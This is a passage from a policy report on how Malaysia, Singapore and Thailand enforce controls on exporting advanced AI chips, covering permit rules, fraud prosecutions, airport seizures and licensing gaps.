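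If the company does need a permit, the directive requires it to attach a re-export licence from the country of origin and a classification from the manufacturer. When the directive came out, a company with no Chinese parent generally needed no American licence to send servers from Johor to Bangkok, so it had no licence to attach. The words "if applicable" on the form suggest that MITI did not insist on one. The United States has required a licence for Thailand since 19 November 2026, so the secretariat now has an American decision to check for that route.

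Permit applicants under the Act normally also supply an end-use statement, in which the buyer declares what the goods are for. Parliament relaxed this requirement in 2017 for transit and transshipment when the applicant does not own the goods. Yusof (2017), in *Strategic Trade Act (Amendment) 2017 Townhall*, explained that such applicants can instead submit invoices, purchase orders or airway bills with similar information. The change made sense for ordinary trade because freight forwarders can rarely get a statement from another company's customer. For AI chips it is a weakness, because a smuggler who has invented a buyer can easily supply an invoice made out to that buyer.

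### The penalties

An individual who knowingly breaks the notice rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million ringgit, or both. A company faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit, about $4.9 million. The maximums are halved for people and companies who acted without intent or knowledge. These figures were minimums in the 2010 bill, and amendments in 2017 turned the Act's minimum penalties into maximums.

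Customs valued the two shipments of AI servers it announced in 2026 at about 50 million ringgit each, so the largest corporate fine would have been about two-fifths of the value of either. Losing the servers would cost a smuggler more than the fine, though a prison sentence may worry the people involved more than either.

MITI told freight forwarders that the directive creates "a legal liability" for them. In October 2025 it ran a one-day, 40-seat workshop for forwarders with the US State Department. Forwarders are a sensible group to train because they book the flights and complete the declarations, but 40 people is a small part of the industry.

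### Whether every shipment needs a permit

MITI has described the rule in three different ways. Its announcement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), stated that "all" exports, transshipments and transits of these chips are subject to a permit. The directive required notice only from someone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a restricted activity. In the guideline, MITI told exporters to send in the form whenever a chip meets the thresholds or they cannot tell whether it does, after which the secretariat would decide about a permit.

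The difference matters because most smuggled AI chips probably have nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction. A company in Shenzhen that wants H100s to train a chatbot is not engaged in a restricted activity in any ordinary sense. It might fall under the second half of the definition if it also did business with a missile programme, but the exporter would have to know or suspect that.

Two law firms noticed the problem within weeks. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes that, on a plain reading, an exporter who neither knows nor suspects a link to such weapons does not have to notify anyone, but it leaves open whether MITI would demand notice anyway. Baker McKenzie reached much the same view and wrote that it "remains to be seen" how far MITI would scrutinise exports to Chinese technology companies for AI applications, the case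 that matters most to Washington. A third firm, DNH, reported both the announcement and the suspicion test without trying to reconcile them.

The table compares the three versions, assuming that the exporter has no suspicion about weapons unless the row states otherwise.

| Movement | Directive, read literally | Guideline | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 H100s from Johor to a chatbot company in Shenzhen | No notice | Notice, then MITI decides on a permit | Permit |
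| 160 H100s from Johor to an institute that the exporter knows designs nuclear missiles | Notice, then a permit if MITI allows the export | Notice, then MITI decides on a permit | Permit |
| 160 H100s from Johor to a university in Bangkok | No notice | Notice, then MITI decides on a permit | Permit |
| Chinese-designed Huawei chips above the thresholds, from Johor to Jakarta | No notice | Notice, then MITI decides on a permit | No permit, because the chips are not American |
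| 160 H100s from Taiwan to Johor, for use there | No notice | No notice | No permit |
| 160 H100s sold by one Malaysian company to another | No notice | No notice | No permit |

MITI has an argument for the broader reading. Section 12 also applies when the authorities have informed an exporter that an item may serve a restricted activity, and in the directive's opening paragraph MITI notifies exporters of a control on AI chips "that may be used in a restricted activity". If that sentence counts as informing them, every exporter of such chips would have to give notice. But the directive then sets out the test of knowledge or suspicion, which would have no purpose if every exporter already had to notify.

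MITI knew how to write the broader rule and did so four weeks after the chip directive, in its *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 2/2025* (2025) on isocyanates, chemicals with nuclear and missile uses. In it, the Controller "informs" exporters that the chemicals may be used in a restricted activity and therefore requires a permit from anyone who wants to ship them, with no suspicion test. The chip directive instead follows the wording of a December 2024 directive on ball bearings. MITI updated the chip directive in December 2025, months after the law firms had published their doubts, and kept the suspicion test.

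Officials seem to apply the broader reading. The guideline's warning signs include shell companies, newly founded buyers and unclear destinations beyond a free-trade zone, which suggest diversion rather than weapons work. When customs officers announced a seizure of AI servers in June 2026, they said that re-exporting them required a permit and did not mention a weapons programme. A careful exporter should therefore submit the form every time. But the defence in a criminal trial could rely on the literal reading, and no Malaysian court appears to have ruled on that reading.

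The ambiguity may be smaller for some servers. The annex includes goods that the Strategic Items List already describes, such as certain encryption equipment, if they also exceed the chip thresholds. Baker McKenzie advised exporters to check the list separately, because a listed item needs a permit regardless of what the exporter suspects.

### Chips "of US origin"

The announcement covers only chips "of US origin", but the directive has no such limit, as both Rahmat Lim and Baker McKenzie pointed out.

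Taken literally, the phrase would exclude most of the chips the US government worries about. NVIDIA's processors mostly come from Taiwan, so an exporter could reasonably write "Taiwan" in the form's "AI Chip Origin Country" field. BIS treats them as foreign-made goods under the foreign direct product rule. MITI presumably meant chips designed by American companies, but a prosecutor would do better to rely on the directive than on the announcement.

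Limiting the rule to American-designed chips would have little effect on smuggling to China, which has no need to smuggle in Huawei's chips, but it would matter more politically. Malaysia can present a rule based only on performance as its own security policy, applied equally to American and Chinese products, while a rule covering only American chips would look more like enforcement on Washington's behalf. The documents exporters must attach already give that impression, since the relevant foreign licence for nearly all of these chips is American.

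### Still off the Strategic Items List

MITI described the July 2025 measure as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the Strategic Items List. It does not appear to have added them. In April 2026, MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations* still showed the list's latest amendment taking effect on 2 June 2025, six weeks before the measure. Malaysia also described the chips as "unlisted" in a notification to the World Trade Organization of 17 July 2026 (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026), and no later change is public.

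Listing the chips would settle the argument over suspicion, because section 9 requires a permit for every listed item. It would also extend the controls to chip brokers, because since 2017 the Act's definition of a broker has included companies that arrange sales of strategic items between foreign countries. An office in Kuala Lumpur that arranges for servers to go straight from Taiwan to China would be a broker if the servers were listed. The directive does not cover such an office while the servers are unlisted, because they never enter Malaysia.

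The minister can list the chips by order, without a new Act, so the delay seems deliberate, but MITI has not explained it. DNH mentions amendments to the Act proposed for 2026, and MITI may be waiting for those. It may also be reluctant to write American thresholds into Malaysian law because BIS changes them so often, although the directive already contains them.

### Seizures, permits and prosecutions

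MITI has published no figures on how many exporters have sent in the form, or how many permits for AI chips it has granted or refused, though it probably has the records. Yusof's presentation gave a total of 16,154 permits under the whole Act by November 2017, for goods of all kinds. The 2010 bill also provided for a register of permit holders that the public could inspect, on conditions set by the Controller.

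The public evidence of enforcement consists mainly of two seizures in the free-trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. On 5 June 2026, customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth 52.9 million ringgit, in a shipment declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars). On 15 October they found 30 more, worth about 50 million ringgit, in a shipment declared as electric components. Both shipments had come from abroad and were bound for another Asian country, which officials did not name. The airport's customs director linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June.

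MITI explicitly applied the directive to free-trade zones, even though goods there have not formally entered the country's market. Section 12 is less clear on this point, because the duty to give notice in the 2010 bill mentions only exports. But the bill defines exporting as taking goods out of Malaysia by land, sea or air, which seems broad enough to include goods that arrived shortly before.

Inspections exposed these shipments. The senders had misdeclared the servers and, at least in October, had no permit. Against such senders, the permit rule is useful mainly because it gives customs a legal reason to keep the goods after an inspection. The two seizures were also small. If each server held eight chips, they came to 816 chips, or roughly 0.2% of the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China in 2025.

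In both cases, officials called in a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment to help with the investigation. No prosecution under the directive had become public by early December 2026. If either case reaches court, it may not settle what section 12 means, because prosecutors could rely on the false declarations instead.

### No licence to import

The permit rule applies when chips leave Malaysia. Importing them requires no Malaysian licence, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). MITI therefore has no dedicated record of how many chips each importer brought in. Importers file customs declarations, but tariff codes classify goods by type rather than computing power, so AI servers can share a code with ordinary servers.

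An import record would let inspectors notice missing chips. If the government knew that a company had imported 800 chips and inspectors found only 500 on site, they could ask about the other 300. Without an import record, the government depends on exporters to report their own shipments and on customs to catch those who don't.

The minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new American rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, and that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of importers (CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026)). The request is reasonable for new shipments, since BIS now receives licence applications and monthly reports about them. NVIDIA, the server makers and their distributors probably have the best records of older shipments,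 many of which needed no American licence.

Malaysia could also collect the names itself by requiring a licence, or even just a registration, for each import. A registration that takes a day would hardly drive investors away, particularly now that they have to wait for an American licence anyway. The likely objection is still that the requirement would deter investment. MITI is responsible for attracting investment as well as for controlling exports, and Teoh reports that data centres made up 43.9%, or 95.8 billion ringgit, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026.

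### The re-export review of November 2026

On 10 November, Johari said that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. On 13 November, MITI denied having cleared Megaspeed or the affiliate, as AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reported. MITI said that its visits to data centres were routine monitoring, not clearance, and that it was working with customs to find out whether chips brought into Malaysia had since left, and whether they had left lawfully. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there had been no indication of Megaspeed moving NVIDIA chips out of the country.

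Deputy minister Sim Tze Tzin gave parliament a fuller description of the review on 19 November, the day the American rule took effect. The authorities are reviewing, under Malaysian law, chips that companies brought into Malaysia or routed through it (Alhadjri and Zain (2026), *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). MITI also planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the American requirements once Washington had formally communicated them (Malaysiakini (2026), *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). Those projects would be an obvious place to start counting chips, but the count could miss smugglers' front companies that have no data centre.

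The reviewers could find that chips went to China and still conclude that nobody broke Malaysian law. Before 14 July 2025, an exporter needed no permit for an AI chip that was not on the Strategic Items List, unless section 12 applied because of a suspected weapons use. For later exports, whether a permit was needed depends on whether the reviewers follow the directive's wording or MITI's announcement. A useful report would therefore give how many chips left Malaysia and where they went, as well as the number of offences. MITI had published no findings by early December.

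## Singapore's use of fraud and customs law

Singapore's police and customs officers look for false statements in the AI chip trade. The country has not announced a permit rule like Malaysia's for these chips. A buyer can commit fraud by telling a server maker that it will use the servers itself when it plans to pass them on, and a trader can break customs law by declaring the wrong final destination. By November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies over one group of server purchases. None of the cases appears to have reached trial.

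### Singapore's policy on other countries' controls

Singapore enforces its own list of strategic goods and United Nations Security Council sanctions, but not export controls that another country has adopted on its own. Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, set out this policy in parliament on 18 February 2025, in a speech quoted in Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*. Tan said that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce such "unilateral" controls, but that it expected companies to take them into account and did not condone companies that deliberately used their association with Singapore to get around them.

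Singapore expects companies to respect American controls, but this expectation is not a legal duty. A company that openly ignores the controls may therefore break no Singaporean law, though lying to get round them is probably illegal. The policy makes sense for a trading state that hosts both American and Chinese companies, because a government that enforced American controls would find it hard to refuse a similar request from China.

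### The three laws

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002 covers the transfer and brokering of listed goods and technology, and the list follows those of the major multilateral export-control groups. Prosecutors must show that an item meets a technical description on the list and that a company moved it without the necessary permit. Offenders face fines, prison or both, with higher penalties for repeat offences.

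The law firm Reed Smith describes a 2023 conviction under this Act. A Singaporean company had bought a sonar system for mapping the seabed and told the Norwegian authorities that it was for Indonesia. The real user was in Myanmar, and Norway had already rejected it twice. The court fined the company more than S$1.1 million (about US$0.8 million) for two exports without permits, and fined two of its managers S$35,000 and S$45,000. Because parts of the system were on the list, the missing permits were enough for a conviction.

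This Act is harder to apply to AI chips because the United States sets its performance thresholds unilaterally, so a chip can need an American licence but no Singaporean permit. Some servers may be on the Singaporean list for other reasons, such as their encryption, but none of the charges announced in the server case is under this Act.

The Regulation of Imports and Exports Act 1995 covers traders' declarations at the border. Under it, prosecutors would have to show that a declaration was false, for example because it gave Malaysia as the final destination of servers bound for another country. The Act provides for fines and prison terms, though lighter ones than for fraud. Customs officers were investigating possible offences under this Act and the Customs Act in February 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The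 police have not announced any charges under either Act.

Prosecutors have relied mainly on section 424B of the Penal Code, which covers fraud by false representation. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, a fine or both, while companies can only be fined. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, described fraud as making false statements to get someone to do something they otherwise would not have done. Prosecutors therefore need evidence of what the buyer told the supplier, that it was untrue and that the buyer was dishonest, but they do not have to show that the chips exceeded any performance threshold.

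### The advisory of April 2025

On 4 April 2025, five weeks after the first charges, Singapore Customs and the trade ministry issued a joint advisory on advanced semiconductors and AI technologies. They repeated the policy on foreign controls and warned of "firm and decisive action" against violations. They also encouraged companies to set up compliance programmes, identify their customers, screen end users and take legal advice where necessary.

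Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Issues Advisory on Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and AI Technologies* calls the advisory a reminder of best practice, and the advisory does not seem to have created any new offence. However, the law firm suggests that directors of a company without such procedures could be seen as failing in their duty of care.

Four days later, Singapore Customs changed its guidance in a way that may matter more in practice. It told traders to fill in the field for country of final destination on customs declarations with the country where the goods will finally go, not just the one in the consignee's address on the invoice. A trader who sends servers to a warehouse in Johor, knowing that they will continue to Shenzhen, can no longer plausibly argue that the form allows "Malaysia" as the answer. The alleged offences in the server case ended before this guidance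 came out, which may be one reason the police have announced no customs charges.

### The charges of 2025

The investigation began with an anonymous tip, which Shanmugam said had not come from the United States or any other government. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. The police were investigating 22 people and companies in all.

The next day, prosecutors charged three men with fraud. Alan Wei, the chief executive of Aperia International, and Aaron Woon, its head of sales, are Singaporean. The third man, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who, according to the police, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. On 6 March, prosecutors added a second fraud charge against Wei and Woon, concerning Supermicro, and charged Li with computer misuse (Chua, 2025, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*).

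A week later, prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million (The Edge Malaysia, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions*, 2025). About US$250 million of that concerned Wei and Woon, according to Chambers. These figures cover transactions under suspicion and do not measure how much equipment reached China.

Shanmugam said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies based in Singapore, and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. The authorities thought the servers might contain NVIDIA chips subject to American controls, but did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia. Newspapers linked the case to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Shanmugam would not speculate about a link, and the police have not publicly established that any of the servers reached DeepSeek or China.

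Tan See Leng said in a February speech that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of NVIDIA's revenue. One percent was about US$1.3 billion in the year to January 2025, so a case of this size is consistent with his figure.

### The charges of 2026

On 2 April 2026, prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) states that Lim allegedly conspired with Wei and Woon to tell Dell's Singapore branch that Aperia would be the end user of the servers, "when this was not the case".

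The case grew in July. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), Wei, Lim and Woon made false statements to Dell, Supermicro and the Taiwanese computer maker Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. Prosecutors also charged companies for the first time and added money-laundering charges. They accuse Wei of putting about S$38 million (about US$29 million) of criminal proceeds into a S$55 million house, which the police have barred anyone from selling. Wei received nine of the new charges on 6 July (Alkhatib, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026).

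On 13 November, prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies that had bought servers from Aperia, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) gives the number of charges against each company.

| Accused | Role, according to the police | Charges announced by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive of the three Aperia companies | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
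| Jenny Lim | Their chief financial officer | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | Their head of sales | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Three Aperia companies | Bought servers from Dell, Supermicro and Asus | 8 of fraud in total |
| Li Ming | Controller of Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 3 of other offences, including fraudulent trading |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Sought to buy servers from Supermicro | 2 of fraud |
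| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | 41 of money laundering |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Bought servers from Aperia International | 6 and 35 of money laundering |

These are all still allegations. The first four defendants had not entered pleas by 1 July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money laundering charges* (2026), and no verdict was public by early December. Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

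### From a lie about the destination to a lie about the user

The alleged lie has become simpler since the case began. Reuters' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro* reports that the March 2025 charge sheets described a false assurance that the servers would not go to anyone other than the authorised consignee or end users. The main allegation in the 2026 police statements is that an Aperia company falsely presented itself as the end user.

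The newer version, that Aperia was not the end user, should be easier to prove. Prosecutors may only need to show that Aperia passed the servers on, and some of that evidence could be in Singapore. To prove that the servers went to an unauthorised place, they would have to trace them through Malaysia and perhaps beyond, using records that only other governments can supply.

In the charges against Shi, for example, the police allege that Superphi and NJ Global Financial acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. If prosecutors can prove those sales, they will have strong evidence that Aperia did not keep the servers for its own use, wherever the machines are now. If each server held eight chips, the 917 held about 7,300, nine times as many as in Malaysia's two airport seizures. The police have not said which chips the servers contained,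 or whether these are the servers that went to Malaysia.

Li is accused of a slightly different lie. According to the police, Li told Supermicro that Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them to other companies. A smuggler might well choose this story, because a rental business explains why a small company with little use for AI would want so many servers.

### Strengths of the fraud approach

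A government can use fraud law without writing or updating a list of chips. Malaysia's thresholds don't cover NVIDIA's H20, but Singapore's approach applies whichever chip the buyer lied about. Singapore's government can also present the prosecutions as protecting honest business in the country rather than as acting for the United States.

The approach suits a billing hub, since the evidence consists of emails, invoices and bank transfers. Dell's Singapore branch received one set of the alleged statements, so Singaporean police could reach both sides of that deal. Investigators can also trace the money to buyers further down the chain. Prosecutors accuse Shi, who is not accused of lying to a server maker, of consenting to purchases that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud.

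Besides the prison terms, a company convicted of money laundering can be fined, for each charge, up to S$1 million or twice the value of the criminal benefits, whichever is greater. The maximum rises with the size of the deal, unlike Malaysia's fixed limit of 20 million ringgit for a company.

### What the fraud approach misses

Under fraud law, prosecutors can act only after someone has lied, and usually after the servers have left. The first alleged false statements date from November 2023, and the police made their first arrests fifteen months later, acting on a tip. A permit rule requires exporters to apply before each shipment, whereas fraud law doesn't require anyone to report a purchase to the police.

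Investigators also need evidence from abroad when the destination is in dispute. Shanmugam said that Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked the United States and Malaysia for information. In the related inquiry into Megaspeed, the police repeatedly sought American help in getting information from Supermicro and received little, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The same problem could arise in the Aperia case, because Supermicro is one of the alleged victims and its staff may be the best witnesses to what the buyers told them.

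The supplier may not have been a victim. In the American indictment of March 2026, prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Supermicro helped to arrange false documents about the end user. If a supplier's own managers know where the servers are going, it is hard to argue that the buyer's lie induced the company to sell. A court might still convict someone for making the false statement, but the defence would have an obvious argument that the supplier was not deceived. A supplier that never asks about the end user poses a similar problem, since the buyer then has no need to lie. Server makers ask largely because of American export rules, so Singapore's prosecutions depend on those rules even though its government does not enforce them.

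Fraud law probably does not cover an honest sale to a user whom the United States wants to exclude. Suppose a Singaporean company buys 100 servers for its own use and says so truthfully. Two years later it runs short of money, sells them to a company in Shenzhen and declares China as the destination. The resale would need an American licence, but the company has deceived no one, so it may have committed no offence in Singapore unless the servers were on the country's strategic goods list. A promise never to resell them would matter only if prosecutors could show that the company already meant to break it when it bought the servers.

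Renting out servers raises the same difficulty. If a company tells its supplier that Chinese customers will use the servers remotely, it has made no false statement to prosecute.

### Dealings with Washington

Singapore had been prosecuting for more than a year when, on 23 March 2026, American lawmakers urged the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to suspend licences for advanced NVIDIA chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam until end users were robustly checked (The Online Citizen's *Fourth individual charged in Singapore over fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports the request). They were reacting to the indictment published four days earlier.

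Shanmugam told parliament on 8 April that Washington had shared nothing about Singaporean involvement in that case. He was also asked whether the government was investigating anyone in Singapore for possible breaches of American controls. He did not answer yes or no, but said Singapore would only investigate breaches of its own laws, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. The reply is consistent with the policy but shows a practical weakness. If the relevant lie is in an American company's files, the Singaporean police may not know there is anything to investigate until the Americans tell them.

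Despite the prosecutions, Singapore was one of the five countries listed in the American rule of November 2026. The digital and trade ministries responded that they were studying the rule, consulting affected companies and talking to the American authorities about its scope. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported that they also wanted to explore "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, a phrase they did not define. If it means easier licensing, Washington will probably want evidence about where chips are and who uses them, which fraud convictions would not provide.

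The new rule could still make Singapore's approach more effective. Suppliers now need an American licence to send advanced chips to most companies in Singapore, so they have a stronger reason to ask each buyer for details of the end user. The answers give the police more statements to check, and prosecutors can use any that are lies.

On 24 November, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated that Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but added that it was working with Washington on sharing information and on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". Wong Pei Ting (2026), in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, also reported the prime minister's complaint that the United States had not supplied all the information Singapore had asked for. Such a mechanism would let Singapore keep its policy while giving American officials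 more of what they need. Its value will depend on whether those officials only receive copies of Singaporean records or can also inspect warehouses and data centres.

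## Border controls in Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and Brazil

None of these six governments appears to have followed Malaysia in adopting the American chip thresholds for its own permits. Five have a general export control law, and Indonesia seems to have none. Most of these laws exist to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so they cover an AI server only if it fits a category that officials wrote for other machines.

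The table gives the position in early December 2026, with Malaysia and Singapore for comparison.

| Place | General export control law | AI chips on its list | Transit and transshipment | End user declared | Known use on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Yes, 2019 | Some servers probably, but computers need no licence until 2027 | Officials can stop a suspicious shipment, but no licence is needed | Yes, for a licence | None; tighter customs checks announced in 2026 |
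| Indonesia | No | No general list | Ordinary customs supervision | No general duty | None |
| Vietnam | Yes, decree of 2025 | Unclear | Yes | Yes, for a licence | None |
| Taiwan | Yes | Some servers probably | Yes, for specified goods going to restricted places | Yes | Huawei and SMIC blacklisted in 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, 2021 | Some servers probably | Yes | Yes, for a permit | None under its own law; assurances to Washington |
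| Brazil | Yes, 1995 | Probably not | The law mainly concerns exports | Yes, for listed goods | None |
| Malaysia | Yes, 2010 | No, but a directive covers them | Yes | Yes | Two airport seizures, no prosecution |
| Singapore | Yes, 2002 | Some servers possibly | Yes, for some listed goods | Yes, for a permit | None; prosecutors use fraud law |

### The older test for computers

The word "probably" appears so often because many governments base their lists on the European Union's, which in turn follows lists agreed between groups of supplier countries. The shared entry for computers doesn't use TPP. It uses adjusted peak performance (APP), which counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers, the long numbers that scientists need for simulations:

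APP = weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, a type once typical of supercomputers, and 0.3 for others. A computer is on the list if its APP exceeds 70.

An H100 performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so a server with eight of them performs about 272 trillion. Even with the lower weight, the server's APP is about 82, which is high enough to put it on the list under this entry. A single H100 outside a server has an APP of at most 31 and would not be listed under this entry.

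NVIDIA's newer B300 is much faster than the H100 at AI work, but it performs only about 1.2 trillion 64-bit operations per second because NVIDIA devoted the chip's space to circuits for the shorter numbers that AI models use. A server with eight B300s has an APP of about 9 with the higher weight. A country that enforced this entry perfectly would therefore require a license for the older server but not the newer one, unless another entry, such as the one for encryption, covered it.

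### Thailand's law and its timetable

Thailand's Trade Control on Weapons of Mass Destruction Related Items Act came into force on 1 January 2020. Baker McKenzie's *New Trade Control on Weapons of Mass Destruction Related Items Act* lists export, re-export, transshipment, transit and brokering among the activities the act covers. But the commerce ministry decides which measures apply to which goods through separate notifications, and it has been slow to issue them.

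Thailand's first compulsory measure took effect in December 2021. If the police, the army or another agency suspects that a shipment is linked to weapons of mass destruction, it can alert the Department of Foreign Trade, whose director-general can forbid the export, transit or transshipment. Baker McKenzie's *Thailand* points out that this makes the government responsible for monitoring, instead of requiring exporters to check their own goods. The measure therefore does little to stop smugglers whom no agency suspects. Like Malaysia's directive when read literally, it is also limited to goods linked to such weapons, and chips for a chatbot company in Shenzhen have no obvious link to them.

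Ignoring an order carries up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 200,000 baht, or both. The maximum fine is roughly $6,000, less than the price of one H100. Under the Customs Act, exporting prohibited goods carries up to ten years in prison and forfeiture.

Thailand began licensing dual-use exports later than planned. *Thailand's Strategic Trade Control Regulatory Updates*, a set of slides by a Thai trade official (Rongratana, 2024), gave the last quarter of 2025 as the start date. In November 2025, a committee of 13 agencies approved a start in early 2026, according to *Commerce ministry launches 'licensing' scheme to control dual-use exports* (The Nation, 2025). The licence requirement took effect on 30 July 2026, but only for nuclear materials and equipment.

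The ministry's new control list, issued in May 2026, is much wider. Alvarez & Marsal's *Thailand's Export Control Regime* (2026) describes it as largely based on the EU's 2023 list, so it would include the computer entry and its APP test. But the ministry is phasing in the licence requirement. According to DHL's *What Are Dual-Use Items (DUI)?*, it will apply to navigation, marine and aerospace goods within 2026 and to the remaining categories, including electronics and computers, within 2027. An H100 server can therefore still leave Thailand without a Thai export licence.

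A second list covers 922 customs tariff lines that officials should watch for suspicious users, but Alvarez & Marsal say it currently creates no separate duty to get a licence or file a report.

The government says it is proceeding in phases to balance security against ease of trade. It gave a similar reason for leaving transit and transshipment out of the licensing scheme. The committee said only that it would study whether it could regulate them without unnecessarily burdening the public or private sectors.

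### What a Thai licence would add

Thailand's licensing procedure looks good, and in some respects better than Malaysia's emailed form. According to PwC Thailand's *Implementation of export control licensing requirement on Dual-Use Items (DUI)* (2026), an exporter applies online with product specifications and a statement from the end user. Each licence is valid for 90 days and covers one shipment to one consignee. The exporter notifies the department before the goods leave and again within 30 days of export, and the department can demand evidence that the goods reached the declared user.

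Thailand's customs computers flag tariff codes that may contain controlled goods, and a flagged shipment can't clear without a licence, an exemption or a reference number from the department. An exporter who uses a flagged code would therefore at least have to enter something, whereas a Malaysian exporter who declares nothing may get through unless an officer opens the crate.

Exporters classify their own products, so what they enter can be false. If their goods share a flagged code but fall below the technical limits, they can enter "EXEMPT99" for faster clearance. A smuggler could do the same, or declare the servers under a different code, as happened at Kuala Lumpur airport. The system would make smugglers leave a false record, which helps prosecutors, but catching them would still depend on inspections.

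### The allegations about OBON

The American indictment of March 2026 did not name the Southeast Asian company that allegedly sent Supermicro's servers on to China. In May, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the company was OBON Corp., based in Bangkok, and that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several final customers (carried by The Star as *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, 2026). US authorities had not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denied having any business relationship with Supermicro or OBON, or ever using banned NVIDIA chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON.

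The identification of "Company-1" as OBON rests on anonymous sources, but Thai trade data fit it fairly closely. Prosecutors say that Supermicro paused shipments to Company-1 in October 2024 for an audit, and import records show that OBON's imports under the customs code for AI servers fell steeply at about that time. They rose sharply in April and May 2025, when prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China, and had slowed again by Supermicro's next audit in August. This evidence is circumstantial and does not show where OBON's servers went.

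The case is awkward for the Thai government because OBON helped create Siam AI, the country's "sovereign" cloud company and its first official NVIDIA cloud partner. Siam AI's chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, is a nephew of former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra and ran OBON until at least May 2024. He told Bloomberg he had left OBON when he launched Siam AI, and that Siam AI was not involved. A person familiar with Siam AI said OBON was one of several firms that had supplied it with servers, so some of OBON's imports may well have stayed in Thailand.

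The quantities should have prompted questions. If an eight-chip server costs about $300,000, the $2.5 billion Company-1 spent would buy about 8,300 of them, but the data centre OBON announced in 2024 was a small one in Bangkok. Thai customs had the import declarations, but nobody was responsible for comparing them with what OBON could plausibly install, and Thailand did not require a licence to export computers. If the servers did go from Thailand to China, the export may have broken Thai law only if someone lied on a customs form.

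### Thailand's response

A government spokesperson declined to comment on the Bloomberg report. The Board of Investment, which grants tax breaks to investors, then announced a partnership with the Customs Department to keep Thailand from becoming a route for chips to China, The Nation reported. The two agencies promised tighter investment rules and customs checks. The board can put pressure on a data-centre company that wants tax breaks, but they give it no leverage over a trader that never applied for any. Thailand does not appear to have charged anyone over the OBON allegations.

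When BIS added Thailand to the countries that need an American licence, the commerce minister, Suphajee Suthumpun, suggested that the effect might be small because few of Thailand's chips come from the United States. Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business newspaper, gives the American share of chip imports as 6–7% in one place and 0.7% in another. Both figures are a poor guide to the rule's effect, because an NVIDIA server shipped from Taiwan also needs an American licence. The minister accepted that import figures alone couldn't show how large the effect would be, because the rule also covers renting chips and serving customers elsewhere.

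Santitarn Sathirathai, an assistant minister at the finance ministry, was more welcoming. He compared the licence to the identity checks banks make on customers, and said that Thailand itself needed to know who owned each data centre, whom it served and how it used the technology. He thought Thailand should have been doing this anyway, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026). The policy is sensible, but so far he has only said what the government ought to do.

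### Taiwan's permits for high-technology goods

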